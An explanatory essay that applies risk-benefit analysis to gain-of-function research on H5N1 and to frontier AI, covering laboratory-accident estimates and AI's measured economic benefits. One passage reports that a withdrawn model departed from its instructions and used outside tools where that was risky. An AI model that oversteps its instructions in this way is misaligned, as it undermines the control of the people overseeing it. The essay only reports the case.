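# Weighing risk against benefit in gain-of-function research and frontier AI

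## What is being weighed in the two cases

Risk-benefit analysis means comparing the good an activity should do with the harm it might do, in order to decide whether to go ahead. It is hardest to apply when the harm is unlikely but enormous and would fall on people who had no say in the decision. Two such activities are gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens, which scientists and governments have argued about since 2011, and building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In both, a fairly small number of specialists take a risk on behalf of everyone else. But the benefits differ so much in size and kind that a verdict on the pathogen research doesn't automatically apply to AI.

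### Gain-of-function research and the ferret experiments

Gain-of-function research consists of experiments that scientists expect to make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or otherwise more dangerous. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Selgelid (2016) writes that the usual aim is to understand how disease agents behave and which of them might cause a pandemic, so that health services can prepare. The term is loose, and the United States Government (2026) defined it broadly in its July policy on high-risk life sciences research, including changes to a pathogen's host range, drug resistance and ability to evade vaccines wherever the consequences for society could be serious. The microbiologist David Relman wanted a narrower definition. At a workshop summarised in the National Research Council's *Potential Risks and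 Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), he said he was concerned about deliberately combining high transmissibility with high pathogenicity, not about enhancing one property alone. The contested work is on potential pandemic pathogens, which could spread around the world from person to person.

Two experiments with H5N1 bird flu started the argument. H5N1 occasionally infects people but does not pass efficiently between them, and both teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. At the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, Ron Fouchier's team altered the virus genetically and then passed it from ferret to ferret (the best animal model for human influenza). *Airborne transmission of influenza A/H5N1 virus between ferrets* (Herfst, Schrauwen and colleagues, 2012) reports that the virus came to spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison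 and the University of Tokyo, instead made a hybrid, described in *Experimental adaptation of an influenza H5 HA confers respiratory droplet transmission* (2012), that joined a mutated H5 surface protein to the other genes of the 2009 pandemic flu virus.

Fouchier called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (quoted by Selgelid), but his team's results were less alarming. Herfst and colleagues found that none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air died, and that a standard antiviral drug still worked against it. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity first recommended that the journals leave out the detailed methods. It later approved full publication of revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

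Supporters of publication expected the findings to help health agencies spot dangerous strains in nature and help manufacturers prepare vaccines. Critics objected that a natural pandemic strain might look different from the laboratory one, that surveillance was too weak to catch it in time, and that vaccine makers were unlikely to stockpile against a strain that did not yet exist. Arturo Casadevall and colleagues offered a different defense, arguing that only an experiment like this could show with certainty that H5N1 had the capacity to spread between mammals. Even if the supporters are right on every point, the ferret experiments offer a *narrow benefit*, a gain confined to a few identifiable uses or groups, so each proposed use can be listed and debated.

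### Frontier AI and its present use

The same frontier AI model can draft letters, write software, translate, explain a medical result and help with research, and its developers don't decide in advance which of these tasks it is for. The harms people fear also range from help with weapons or cyberattacks to systems that escape human control. Some researchers call the worst of these existential, meaning they could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

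OpenAI's ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users by September 2026. By December the company claimed 1.2 billion, with more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). In February the figures were 900 million users and 50 million subscribers, so users grew by a third in about ten months while subscribers doubled, as ПРАЙМ's *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026) notes. Google's Gemini app and Meta's assistant each have around a billion users too, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns that those are monthly figures, while OpenAI's are weekly. All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and they measure use rather than benefit.

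OpenAI's Dots, an agent that works through its own virtual computer, can book a table, order groceries, draft an email or watch a website for changes. Each errand saves someone a few minutes. This is a *diffuse benefit*, a gain spread over very many people and uses, often small for each and hard to itemise. The total can be huge, but it is easy to overlook or exaggerate because it is so hard to itemise.

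### Who gains, who pays and who bears the risk

A laboratory accident endangers the staff first, and the US record on staff safety is fairly good. Between 2005 and 2012, US laboratories reported 1,059 releases of the most tightly regulated pathogens, with ten resulting infections among workers and no evidence of spread to the public, according to figures in the National Research Council summary. These figures are somewhat reassuring about how often accidents happen, but much less so about what would follow if the escaped agent were a flu strain selected for airborne spread. Such a virus would reach people in other countries who had never heard of the experiment. The benefits would go disproportionately to richer people and richer countries, as the bioethicist Alta Charo argued, because they have the health systems to turn a finding into treatment. Frontier AI also puts both users and non-users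 at risk, but unlike with gain-of-function research, a large share of the people at risk already get some benefit from it.

Gain-of-function research and frontier AI are funded differently. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that both ferret studies were sub-contracts under a single NIH award. A government can therefore stop paying for such work if it thinks the work is too dangerous. The US did so with a funding pause in 2014 and again in its 2026 policy, which bars federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The United States Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping privately funded research would need further legislation. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so there is no grant to withdraw. Most of the direct beneficiaries contribute nothing through subscriptions, since only about one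 in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for it.

Few groups do the most dangerous work in either field. Relman thought that the experiments nobody should do were "very few and far between", but he expected more people to become able to do them, because the techniques were getting cheaper and easier and companies had begun to run experiments to order. In AI, a handful of leading developers compete, and if one stops, its customers can go to another.

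The benefit of the ferret work is uncertain because the work saves lives only if the result carries over from ferrets to people, the natural strain resembles the artificial one, surveillance finds that strain, and someone then makes and distributes a vaccine. If any of these fails, the work yields only knowledge. Some of AI's benefit is already here, because people choose to use the models every week. But the boldest hopes, such as cures for major diseases or much faster economic growth, depend on models that don't exist yet, so those benefits are forecasts, just as the catastrophe is.

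The benefit to weigh is therefore usually the *marginal benefit*, the part that people would lose if the contested step were not taken, rather than the technology's total benefit. Relman held that in almost every case other experiments, or wider surveys of viruses already in nature, would supply the critical knowledge and many of the benefits. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani likewise wanted gain-of-function studies judged by what they add to safer approaches. Casadevall, by contrast, claimed that nothing else could have settled the H5N1 question, which implies that the marginal benefit was large. The same reasoning applies to AI. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which too often departed from its instructions and sometimes used outside tools even where that was risky. It released GPT-6.1 Sol instead, which TVN24 describes as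 almost as advanced and five times cheaper. If that description is right, users lost only the difference between Astra and Sol.

### The break-even risk

The simplest way to combine these quantities is to compare expected gain with expected loss. Let *B* be the benefit if all goes well, *L* the loss if there is a catastrophe, and *p* the probability of the catastrophe. Going ahead brings *B* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*. Holding back brings nothing and costs nothing. So the rule is to proceed if

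(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*.

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *B* > *p*(*B* + *L*). The two sides balance at the *break-even risk*,

*p\** = *B*/(*B* + *L*),

and the rule permits the activity whenever the real risk is below *p\**. Put as odds, the formula is even simpler: at break-even, the odds of catastrophe equal *B*/*L*.

An example in invented units shows how the break-even risk *p\** depends on the benefit *B*. If a programme of experiments has a benefit of 1 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000, *p\** is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. If a technology has a benefit of 1,000 and the same potential loss, *p\** is 1,000/11,000, or about 9.1%. Someone who believed that each activity carried a 1% chance of catastrophe would have to reject the experiments, because their risk is a hundred times too high, and accept the technology, because its risk is well below the break-even level.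 The two cases differ only in *B*, and that difference drives most of the arguments in this subject.

The break-even risk depends on the size of the benefit relative to the loss, so the higher figure for AI can fall in two ways. If existing models already supply nine-tenths of the 1,000 units of benefit, *B* falls to 100 and *p\** to about 1%. The loss may also be greater for AI, since the world can recover from a pandemic that kills millions but not from extinction. If the AI catastrophe is a thousand times worse, with *L* at 10 million units, a benefit of 1,000 gives a break-even risk of about 0.01%, the same as for the experiments.

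### Assumptions behind the rule

Applying the formula requires numbers that people can agree on, and estimates for gain-of-function research are far apart. Selgelid reproduces a summary in which Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that one high-containment laboratory does such work, with between 2 million and 1.4 billion deaths. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures gives a range of 200 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year (the summary prints 2,000 for the lower end, apparently by mistake). To pass the test, a year's work would have to save at least that many lives that safer research would not. Fouchier started from the same data, allowed for his own precautions, and estimated one pandemic in 33 billion years. Even at 1.4 billion deaths, that is about 0.04 expected deaths a year, which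 almost any benefit would outweigh. Lipsitch and Inglesby dispute his calculation. With estimates of *p* this far apart, people could agree on the size of *B* and still disagree about whether the research passes the test.

*B* and *L* must also be measured in the same unit. Deaths can be counted in principle, but Casadevall and colleagues also want to include scientific knowledge, and reasonable people disagree about whether knowledge has value apart from its uses. Gryphon Scientific, which the US government hired for its own assessment, planned to describe the benefits in words because the data would not support numerical estimates. Benefits of AI such as time saved on email are no easier to convert into lives.

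Another assumption is that *B* and *L* are independent, but revising *B* often means revising *L* too. When critics objected that results in ferrets might not hold for humans, Casadevall and Michael Imperiale replied that the danger was then doubtful as well. They have a point, and something similar holds in AI, where the ability that makes a model useful to a chemist may also help a poisoner.

The rule adds up gains and losses and gives the same result whether or not the people at risk share in the benefit. Anyone who uses it alone is therefore assuming that the gains and losses are shared fairly, or that fairness doesn't matter. Relman clearly thought fairness did matter, since he called it unethical to expose so much of the public to a risk and then consult only scientists.

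Finally, the formula compares going ahead with never going ahead, as though waiting would lose the benefit for good. In practice, the work may be done later or more safely, in which case the only loss is from the delay. But holding back may also do harm, which the formula sets at zero. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected to the 2026 policy on these grounds, warning that a broad ban would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

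Where these assumptions fail, people use other tools. The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proven harm. The *burden of proof* determines which side must supply the evidence and which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A *moratorium* halts a whole class of work until a set date or until some condition is met. Influenza researchers imposed one on their own gain-of-function studies from January 2012 to February 2013.

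## What the gain-of-function assessment measured and what it could not

When the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research in October 2014, it also wanted an independent assessment of the risks and benefits. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, won the $1.1 million contract, and its draft report of December 2015 was 1,001 pages long, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The eight-month study covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It ranked experiments by risk fairly convincingly, but its estimate of the absolute risk was weak, and it did not quantify the benefits.

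### How Gryphon set up the comparison

Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, presented it to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in January 2016. NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016) includes his slides and the replies of six panellists. Gryphon calculated the risk of accidents (biosafety), partly quantified the risk of theft, sabotage and misuse (biosecurity), and described the benefits in words. Throughout, it compared modified viruses with unmodified natural (*wild-type*) strains, and the benefits with what other kinds of research could provide.

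For accidents, Gryphon split the path to a pandemic into three steps: someone catches the virus from the laboratory, the infection starts an outbreak that local health authorities fail to contain, and the outbreak spreads around the world. The team estimated the chance of an infection with fault trees, which trace it back to the combinations of mistakes and equipment failures that could cause it. They estimated the chance that the infection would start an uncontained outbreak with a branching-process model, in which each case infects a random number of other people. They then used conventional epidemic models to estimate the number of cases and deaths, and multiplied the results from all three steps to calculate the risk.

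*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) gives the example of a laboratory that alters a recent seasonal flu strain so that people's existing immunity no longer protects them. An outbreak of the altered strain would be two to three times as likely to escape control, and a global epidemic would kill about ten times as many people, so the risk would be roughly 20 to 30 times as high. This comparison doesn't require knowing how often laboratory workers infect themselves, because that rate is the same for both strains and cancels out.

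That was fortunate, because Gryphon found almost no data on human error in biology laboratories apart from some figures on animal bites. Most accidents there begin with a spill, a slip, a cut or a misused centrifuge, so the team had to borrow error rates from other industries. Casagrande says this ruled out a rigorous estimate of absolute risk. Without one, the 20-fold increase is hard to interpret, since 20 times a tiny risk may still be tiny. No agency had said how much risk was acceptable even for work on wild-type strains, and Casagrande thought much of the disagreement came from different opinions about that baseline.

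### What the risk figures showed

Gryphon's models suggest that even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of accidents would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Precautions also matter a lot. Someone working on pandemic flu at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, is about 10% as likely to cause an infection as someone working on seasonal flu at level 2. Someone working on the SARS virus, also at level 3, is about 3% as likely.

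The most dangerous product would be a flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected. In the January slides, Gryphon rated this combination as riskier than any wild-type strain yet identified. For bird flu, greater transmissibility was the only change that raised the risk significantly, because wild bird flu doesn't spread well enough between people to cause a pandemic. So the assessment singled out the type of experiment that Fouchier and Kawaoka had done. SARS would need only a modest increase in transmissibility to become much more dangerous, and MERS would need a large one, but scientists then had no animal model they could use to attempt either.

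Gryphon used the 1918 pandemic virus as its main yardstick, and four of the six panellists questioned the choice. Relman saw no basis for it. Thomas Inglesby, a physician at the UPMC Center for Health Security, pointed out that a laboratory pandemic far milder than 1918 would still be shocking. Casagrande later replaced the yardstick for a different reason. The 2009 pandemic virus had left many people partly immune to its 1918 relative, so each person infected with the 1918 strain would now infect only about 1.2 others. The 1957 strain would infect about 1.7, so it could cause over 100 times as many cases and, though a tenth as deadly, around ten times as many deaths.

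Gryphon concluded that deliberate acts deserved as much attention as accidents. A thief who secretly infects a member of the public is much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected laboratory worker, whom colleagues monitor and can isolate. One such act every 50 to 200 years would match the risk from accidents. But Gryphon saw little remaining danger in publishing influenza results, since the methods for making dangerous strains were already in print. Relman and Inglesby rejected this, because new experiments could reveal worse combinations of traits or more efficient ways of producing them. They seem right, since the government wanted advice about experiments nobody had done yet.

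### Why Gryphon could not calculate the benefit

An accident can cause a pandemic only through a fairly well-understood series of events. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, argue that this makes the risk calculable. Analysts can estimate each step from accident records and models of disease spread, even though the records are incomplete and some inputs, such as how well a new virus would spread among people, cannot be tested. Insurers already price terrorism and cyberattack risks using evidence no better than this.

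Analysts don't know the steps by which research leads to benefits. Scientists do an experiment partly because they can't predict the result, and they know even less about how other people will use it. Farquhar and colleagues write that for benefits, "even specifying the scenarios is impossible". They therefore propose pricing only the risk and leaving funders to judge scientific merit as they do now. The same difficulty affects forecasts of what future AI models might discover, but it applies much less to the ways people already use existing models.

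Gryphon instead collected every argument for and against the research, contacted the people who had made them, interviewed scientists and tried to confirm or refute each claim. Inglesby complained that most interviewees supported the work or came from institutions that did, and that the report presented their opinions as fact. He also noted that Gryphon had judged risks over five years but benefits over any length of time. Fouchier had the opposite complaint, that the study left out long-term benefits and curiosity-driven research. He thought nobody could quantify the risks or the benefits, so weighing them was impossible or at best subjective.

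Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) were more optimistic about comparing benefits. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, they observe that scientists judge which experiments are most promising every time they plan a week's work or review a grant. They ask whether a fixed budget for fighting flu does more good if it includes these experiments or if that money is spent elsewhere. This is a sensible way to rank projects, but ranking an experiment first doesn't show that it is worth a given number of expected deaths.

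### How far apart the risk estimates are

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that each laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. They began with the infection rate at US level-3 laboratories, which was four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. They multiplied that rate by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start uncontrolled spread. To estimate deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected.

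Their paper also explains the odd lower figure in the summary that Selgelid reproduced. A 24% infection rate and a 1% fatality rate give about 17 million deaths, not the 2 million that Lipsitch and Inglesby printed. Since 0.01% of 17 million is about 1,700, their lower total of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year is roughly right, and the figure of 200 derived from the mistaken 2 million is too low.

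They admitted that their estimate might be too high, because most of this work happens in laboratories with better protection than ordinary level 3, and because a virus that spreads in ferrets may not spread in people. But it could also be too low, because their denominator included laboratories at other safety levels and some countries have weaker standards than the United States. A second set of records, from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of level-3 work, or about one for every 100 full-time years. At that rate, the expected toll is 10,000 to over 10 million deaths for each person-year of work.

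In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier reached his far lower figure by multiplying the factors in the table below. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every factor.

| Step | Fouchier's assumption | Reply by Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of infection | Below 1 in 70,000 person-years, since no reported case involved a virus | Zero cases don't justify this limit, and the 70,000 years include work on bacteria and at other safety levels |
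| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 times fewer infections | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinating staff | 65% fewer infections | The accident records already include many vaccinated workers, and the vaccine may fail against a new strain |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 80% fewer infections | Same objection, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| Less virus shed by treated staff | 100 times less onward spread | Probably 5 to 8 times less |
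| Quarantine | 100 times less onward spread | No data, and it works only if someone notices in time |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Half as transmissible | Contradicts the original reason for using ferrets |

Fouchier's factors imply that, in a facility ten people can enter, an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest risk estimate is about 40 million times greater. Fouchier's figure includes a combined 10,000-fold reduction for reduced shedding and quarantine, but he had no direct measurements of either for his staff.

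Multiplying the factors also assumes that the precautions fail independently. Stephen Eubank, a modeller at Virginia Tech, warned the NSABB panel about hidden assumptions of this kind. If a worker doesn't notice an exposure, she gets no antiviral drug and doesn't go into quarantine, so several protections fail at once. Suppose, for illustration, that one infection in ten goes unnoticed and that its chance of spreading is at the top of the 5% to 60% range, halved because the virus is adapted to ferrets. If all of Fouchier's other numbers stay the same, his 33 billion years falls to about 7 million. With a death toll of 1.4 billion, that is around 200 expected deaths a year instead of 0.04. One in ten is not an extravagant guess, since a review cited by Lipsitch and Inglesby found no direct cause for most laboratory infections.

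The historical record partly supports Fouchier. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* mentions 639 reports of releases from US laboratories between 2004 and 2010, with 11 infections, no deaths and no onward spread. But if none of the 11 infections involved a virus, as Fouchier says, they provide little evidence of how an engineered flu strain would spread. He adds that his field had recorded no infections in a decade of transmission studies. This is encouraging evidence about the field's precautions, but a decade is too short to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand years from one in a billion years.

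Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, took a third approach using Gryphon's figures. Klotz (2015) explains in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* that Gryphon knew of no infections at about 100 mostly seasonal-flu laboratories in 20 years, so its team considered what would follow if three had gone unreported, a rate of 0.15% per laboratory-year. Klotz multiplied 3% of that rate, the relative rate for SARS laboratories, by Gryphon's 0.4% chance that an infection with seasonal flu causes a pandemic (a 2% chance of a local outbreak times a 20% chance that it spreads globally). This gives a chance of a pandemic of about 1.8 in 10 million per laboratory-year. If a pandemic killed 90 million people, the expected toll would be 16.4 deaths per laboratory-year.

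Klotz's risk amounts to one pandemic in more than 5 million laboratory-years, but he points out that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects with 16.4 expected deaths a year. He also thinks the true number may be 820, because an infected researcher could start a pandemic without causing a local outbreak first. That correction is probably too large, because Gryphon gives laboratories credit for monitoring and isolating their staff, and removing the local-outbreak step may also remove this protection. Klotz's 0.4% may be too low, though, because he used the odds for seasonal flu, and people would have less immunity to an airborne H5N1 strain.

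The dispute is partly about how deadly the virus would be. The ferrets that caught Fouchier's strain through the air survived, but Lipsitch and Inglesby note that there were only six of them. With so few animals, the true death rate could still be as high as 46%. When Fouchier's team put the virus directly into the windpipes of six other ferrets, all six died.

### What the experiments add to safer research

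Gryphon's strongest findings on benefits concern experiments that few people wanted to stop. Manufacturers need vaccine viruses that grow quickly in eggs or cells, and Gryphon called the experiments that improve growth "uniquely critical" for producing enough vaccine. It said the same of experiments that test whether a virus can become resistant to a new drug. Developers need those experiments for regulatory approval. Inglesby accepted that increasing the yield of vaccine viruses was worthwhile, since the techniques also weaken the strains. But he complained that including such work made the whole field look safer and more useful than the small part he wanted to stop.

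For experiments that make animal flu more transmissible, Gryphon's January slides make the weaker claim that such work can help health agencies decide which animal viruses to make vaccines against before a pandemic. Other data contributed more to these decisions, but the experiments were particularly helpful when a virus had just emerged. Casagrande's later slides list transmissibility studies among those with "critical" benefits.

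Daniel Jernigan, who ran the influenza division of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gave the best evidence that anyone uses the results of gain-of-function studies. His staff kept an inventory of worrying genetic changes, drawn partly from these studies, and consulted it when they investigated H5N1 cases in Cambodia, a rise in cases in Egypt and the new H7N9 virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby don't dispute this, but they say nobody has shown that it improved the CDC's decisions, because nobody knows whether the strains the CDC picked out were more dangerous than the rest.

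Some examples support their view. Before the ferret experiments, scientists had linked a mutation called E627K to severe disease and transmission, and it appeared repeatedly in those experiments. It caused concern when it turned up in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus, but it didn't increase severity or transmission in that virus. The mutations from the two ferret studies don't reliably let even other H5N1 strains attach to human cells, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. No one has ever identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic. Kanta Subbarao, an NIH virologist who defended the research, agreed that a virus without any known markers may still be dangerous.

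Ferret experiments are still informative, though. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* compares 240 estimates of transmission and finds that results in ferrets explain 66% of the variation between flu subtypes in people, although the samples are too small to support a firm conclusion about any single strain. A relationship this strong helps both sides, because it means that the experiments are more informative and that the viruses they produce are more likely to spread in humans. Fouchier wants to count the added information while playing down the added risk, and Lipsitch and Inglesby do the reverse, though they accept that doubts about ferrets reduce the risk somewhat.

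Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, apply a test from the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics written after the Nazi medical trials. An experiment that endangers life must offer benefits that are large enough to offset the danger and that safer methods cannot provide. They argue that safer methods would do more for surveillance and vaccine design. Scientists can compare natural strains, study separate viral components, work with weakened viruses or use computer models. Gryphon rated some of the risks of these methods as vanishingly small.

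Fouchier replied that Gryphon had also found "stringent limitations" in the alternatives when used alone. A test on a single viral protein, for instance, can't show that a complete virus will pass from one animal to another. Critics concede that only gain-of-function experiments can answer certain questions, but consider those questions too narrow to matter much for public health.

The proof that H5N1 could spread between mammals is the best example. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that only gain-of-function experiments could have supplied it, but they found no effect on preparations for an H5N1 pandemic. Some countries were stockpiling vaccine before the experiments. Peter Palese, a flu expert who had doubted that H5N1 was a major threat, still thought afterwards that whether it could spread between people was an open question. This won't much trouble someone who values the knowledge for its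 own sake, but Relman thought knowledge alone couldn't justify a large risk to the public.

### The 1918 virus and H5N1 since 2024

In 2005, scientists finished reconstructing the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Critics at the time said the scientists were promising vague future benefits. Farquhar and colleagues think the work has since plausibly produced real benefits, perhaps including help in managing the 2009 pandemic, though their source is the scientists who did the reconstruction. This example is a fair warning against dismissing research because nobody can say what it is for. But Lipsitch and Inglesby make the good point that unexpected benefits could equally come from whatever else the money would have paid for.

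The spread of H5N1 in American dairy cattle, first confirmed in March 2024, is a more direct test. Over the next year the CDC counted about 70 human infections in the United States, most of them mild and among farm workers, and found no spread from person to person. The virus from the first infected dairy worker, in Texas, carried E627K, the mutation that had caused the false alarm in 2009. An inventory of mutations gave laboratories a reason to look closely at that sample, but the marker didn't predict an epidemic. The mild cases also suggest that a 60% fatality rate is a poor guide to the cattle strain, although an engineered or older strain could be much worse. None of this shows whether the ferret experiments will help if H5N1 starts to spread between people, the situation their supporters had in mind.

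### How large the benefit would have to be

Even without an estimate of the benefit, it is possible to work out how large it would have to be. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarises Gryphon's findings as a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in this kind of US research causes a pandemic. It also cites a toll of 4 million to 80 million deaths from a laboratory outbreak of wild-type flu. Take the upper figures, so that *p* is 0.1% and *L* is 80 million. The break-even rule then requires

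*B* = *pL*/(1 − *p*) ≈ 80,000 lives a year.

Suppose the benefit comes entirely from a better response to natural pandemics, which Fouchier says have occurred about every 30 years. The research would then have to save 30 × 80,000, or 2.4 million, lives in each one. If a natural pandemic would also kill 80 million people, that is 3% of the deaths, which doesn't sound impossible for research that brought a vaccine forward by a few weeks. If the next pandemic would kill only 4 million, the research would have to prevent 60% of the deaths, which is very hard to believe.

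These have to be lives that safer research would not have saved. If safer research can deliver nine-tenths of the benefit, the total number of lives saved has to be ten times as large, or 30% of the deaths in the 80-million case. The calculation also leaves out theft and misuse. Gryphon thought these about as serious as accidents, so including them would roughly double the requirement.

Gryphon's draft did give a rough number for one benefit. According to Inglesby, it implied that gain-of-function research might have revealed warning signs in the 2009 virus, sped up the vaccine and prevented hundreds of thousands of cases, though he saw no evidence for this. If the research had prevented 500,000 cases, then even at the 0.35% fatality rate that Casagrande gives for the deadlier 1957 strain, it would have saved about 1,750 lives in one pandemic, a tiny fraction of the 2.4 million required.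 At the bottom of the risk range, with a 0.002% chance of 4 million deaths, the requirement falls to 80 lives a year, or 2,400 per pandemic, and the research comes close to breaking even.

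## What frontier AI's benefits are and which of them depend on the next model

AI already has a billion or more users, and economists have started asking them how much they value it. Gryphon could not do the same for the ferret experiments, because nobody knew who would benefit from them. The evidence for AI's benefits is strongest for what people get from existing models, weaker for the effect on the economy, and weakest for the largest hoped-for benefits, such as cures for major diseases.

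### What the models are worth to their users

Most people pay nothing for a chatbot, so revenue is a poor guide to its value. Economists instead estimate *consumer surplus*, the value users get beyond what they pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under that curve is the average value, which was $124.50 a month in March 2026. Multiplying this by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives about $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a newer figure of $183 billion for July 2026.

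The $172 billion is far more than the main developers' worldwide consumer revenue, which was only about $14 billion in 2025, and people mostly get the tools for free. But the average is much higher than what a typical user reported. In March, half of the users would have given up the tools for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued them at that amount, the total would be around $16 billion. Most of the $172 billion therefore comes from a minority of users who value the tools much more highly.

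The estimate could be wrong in either direction. People may answer differently when nobody is going to take their chatbot away. The calculation also ignores any value above $500, which 12% of people refused, and any effects on people other than the user. Still, someone can check the estimate by repeating the survey, and supporters of gain-of-function research never had an estimate of its benefits that could be checked this way.

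### From faster tasks to finished work

In most controlled studies, AI speeds up the task it is used for. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of thirteen models. Those with a model earned 81% more base pay per minute because they finished sooner, and expert graders rated their work higher. The gains came mainly from analysis and writing. On tasks that needed several tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, though participants had only a basic chatbot with limited access to other software.

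One exception is a 2025 trial, described in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), in which experienced programmers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it. They were working on code they already knew well, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, so the AI had less to offer. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is better evidence that people misjudge their own speed than that AI slows programmers down today.

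Doing a task faster doesn't always lead to more finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers a year earlier. With the full range of tools, programmers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180% more batches of changes (*commits*), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. People still have to review the code and decide what to publish, and writing more code does little to replace that work.

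The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. Demirer and his co-authors found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they checked, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be bad, or users may not have found the good ones yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where some of the gains may be.

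Companies report a similar gap. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), 80% said AI had made them more productive. Only 37% said it had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, even though more organisations were using AI widely. Profit can understate the benefit, however, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them all to cut prices, so customers gain while profits stay the same.

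National statistics are only starting to show an effect from AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas at first saw no sign of one in aggregate data. He changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the US figures, but warned that the question was not settled.

### Science and medicine

AI's best-known scientific success is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold is a specialised system, so it is not a benefit of frontier AI. General models also help researchers, often by writing their code, but someone has to check the results. *The Customer Is the Builder* mentions a physicist who found an invalid calculation in an AI agent's program after the program had passed its numerical tests.

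The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks AI might eventually cure cancer and heart disease, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, though he stresses that his models don't predict anything. In a later paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate that faster discovery through AI-assisted research would raise labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even if AI advances extremely fast. The gain is small because research still depends on physical work such as running experiments, and new ideas take time to accumulate. They call this figure a probable lower bound because their model leaves out some of the ways AI could speed up its own development.

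### Why growth forecasts differ a hundredfold

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, has made the best-known low forecast. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. If 5% of the economy's tasks become 13% cheaper, for example, the whole economy becomes about 0.65% more productive. He estimated a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. By June 2026 his estimate was 0.55%, with GDP 1% to 1.5% higher, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He is cautious partly because most productivity studies look at easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy.

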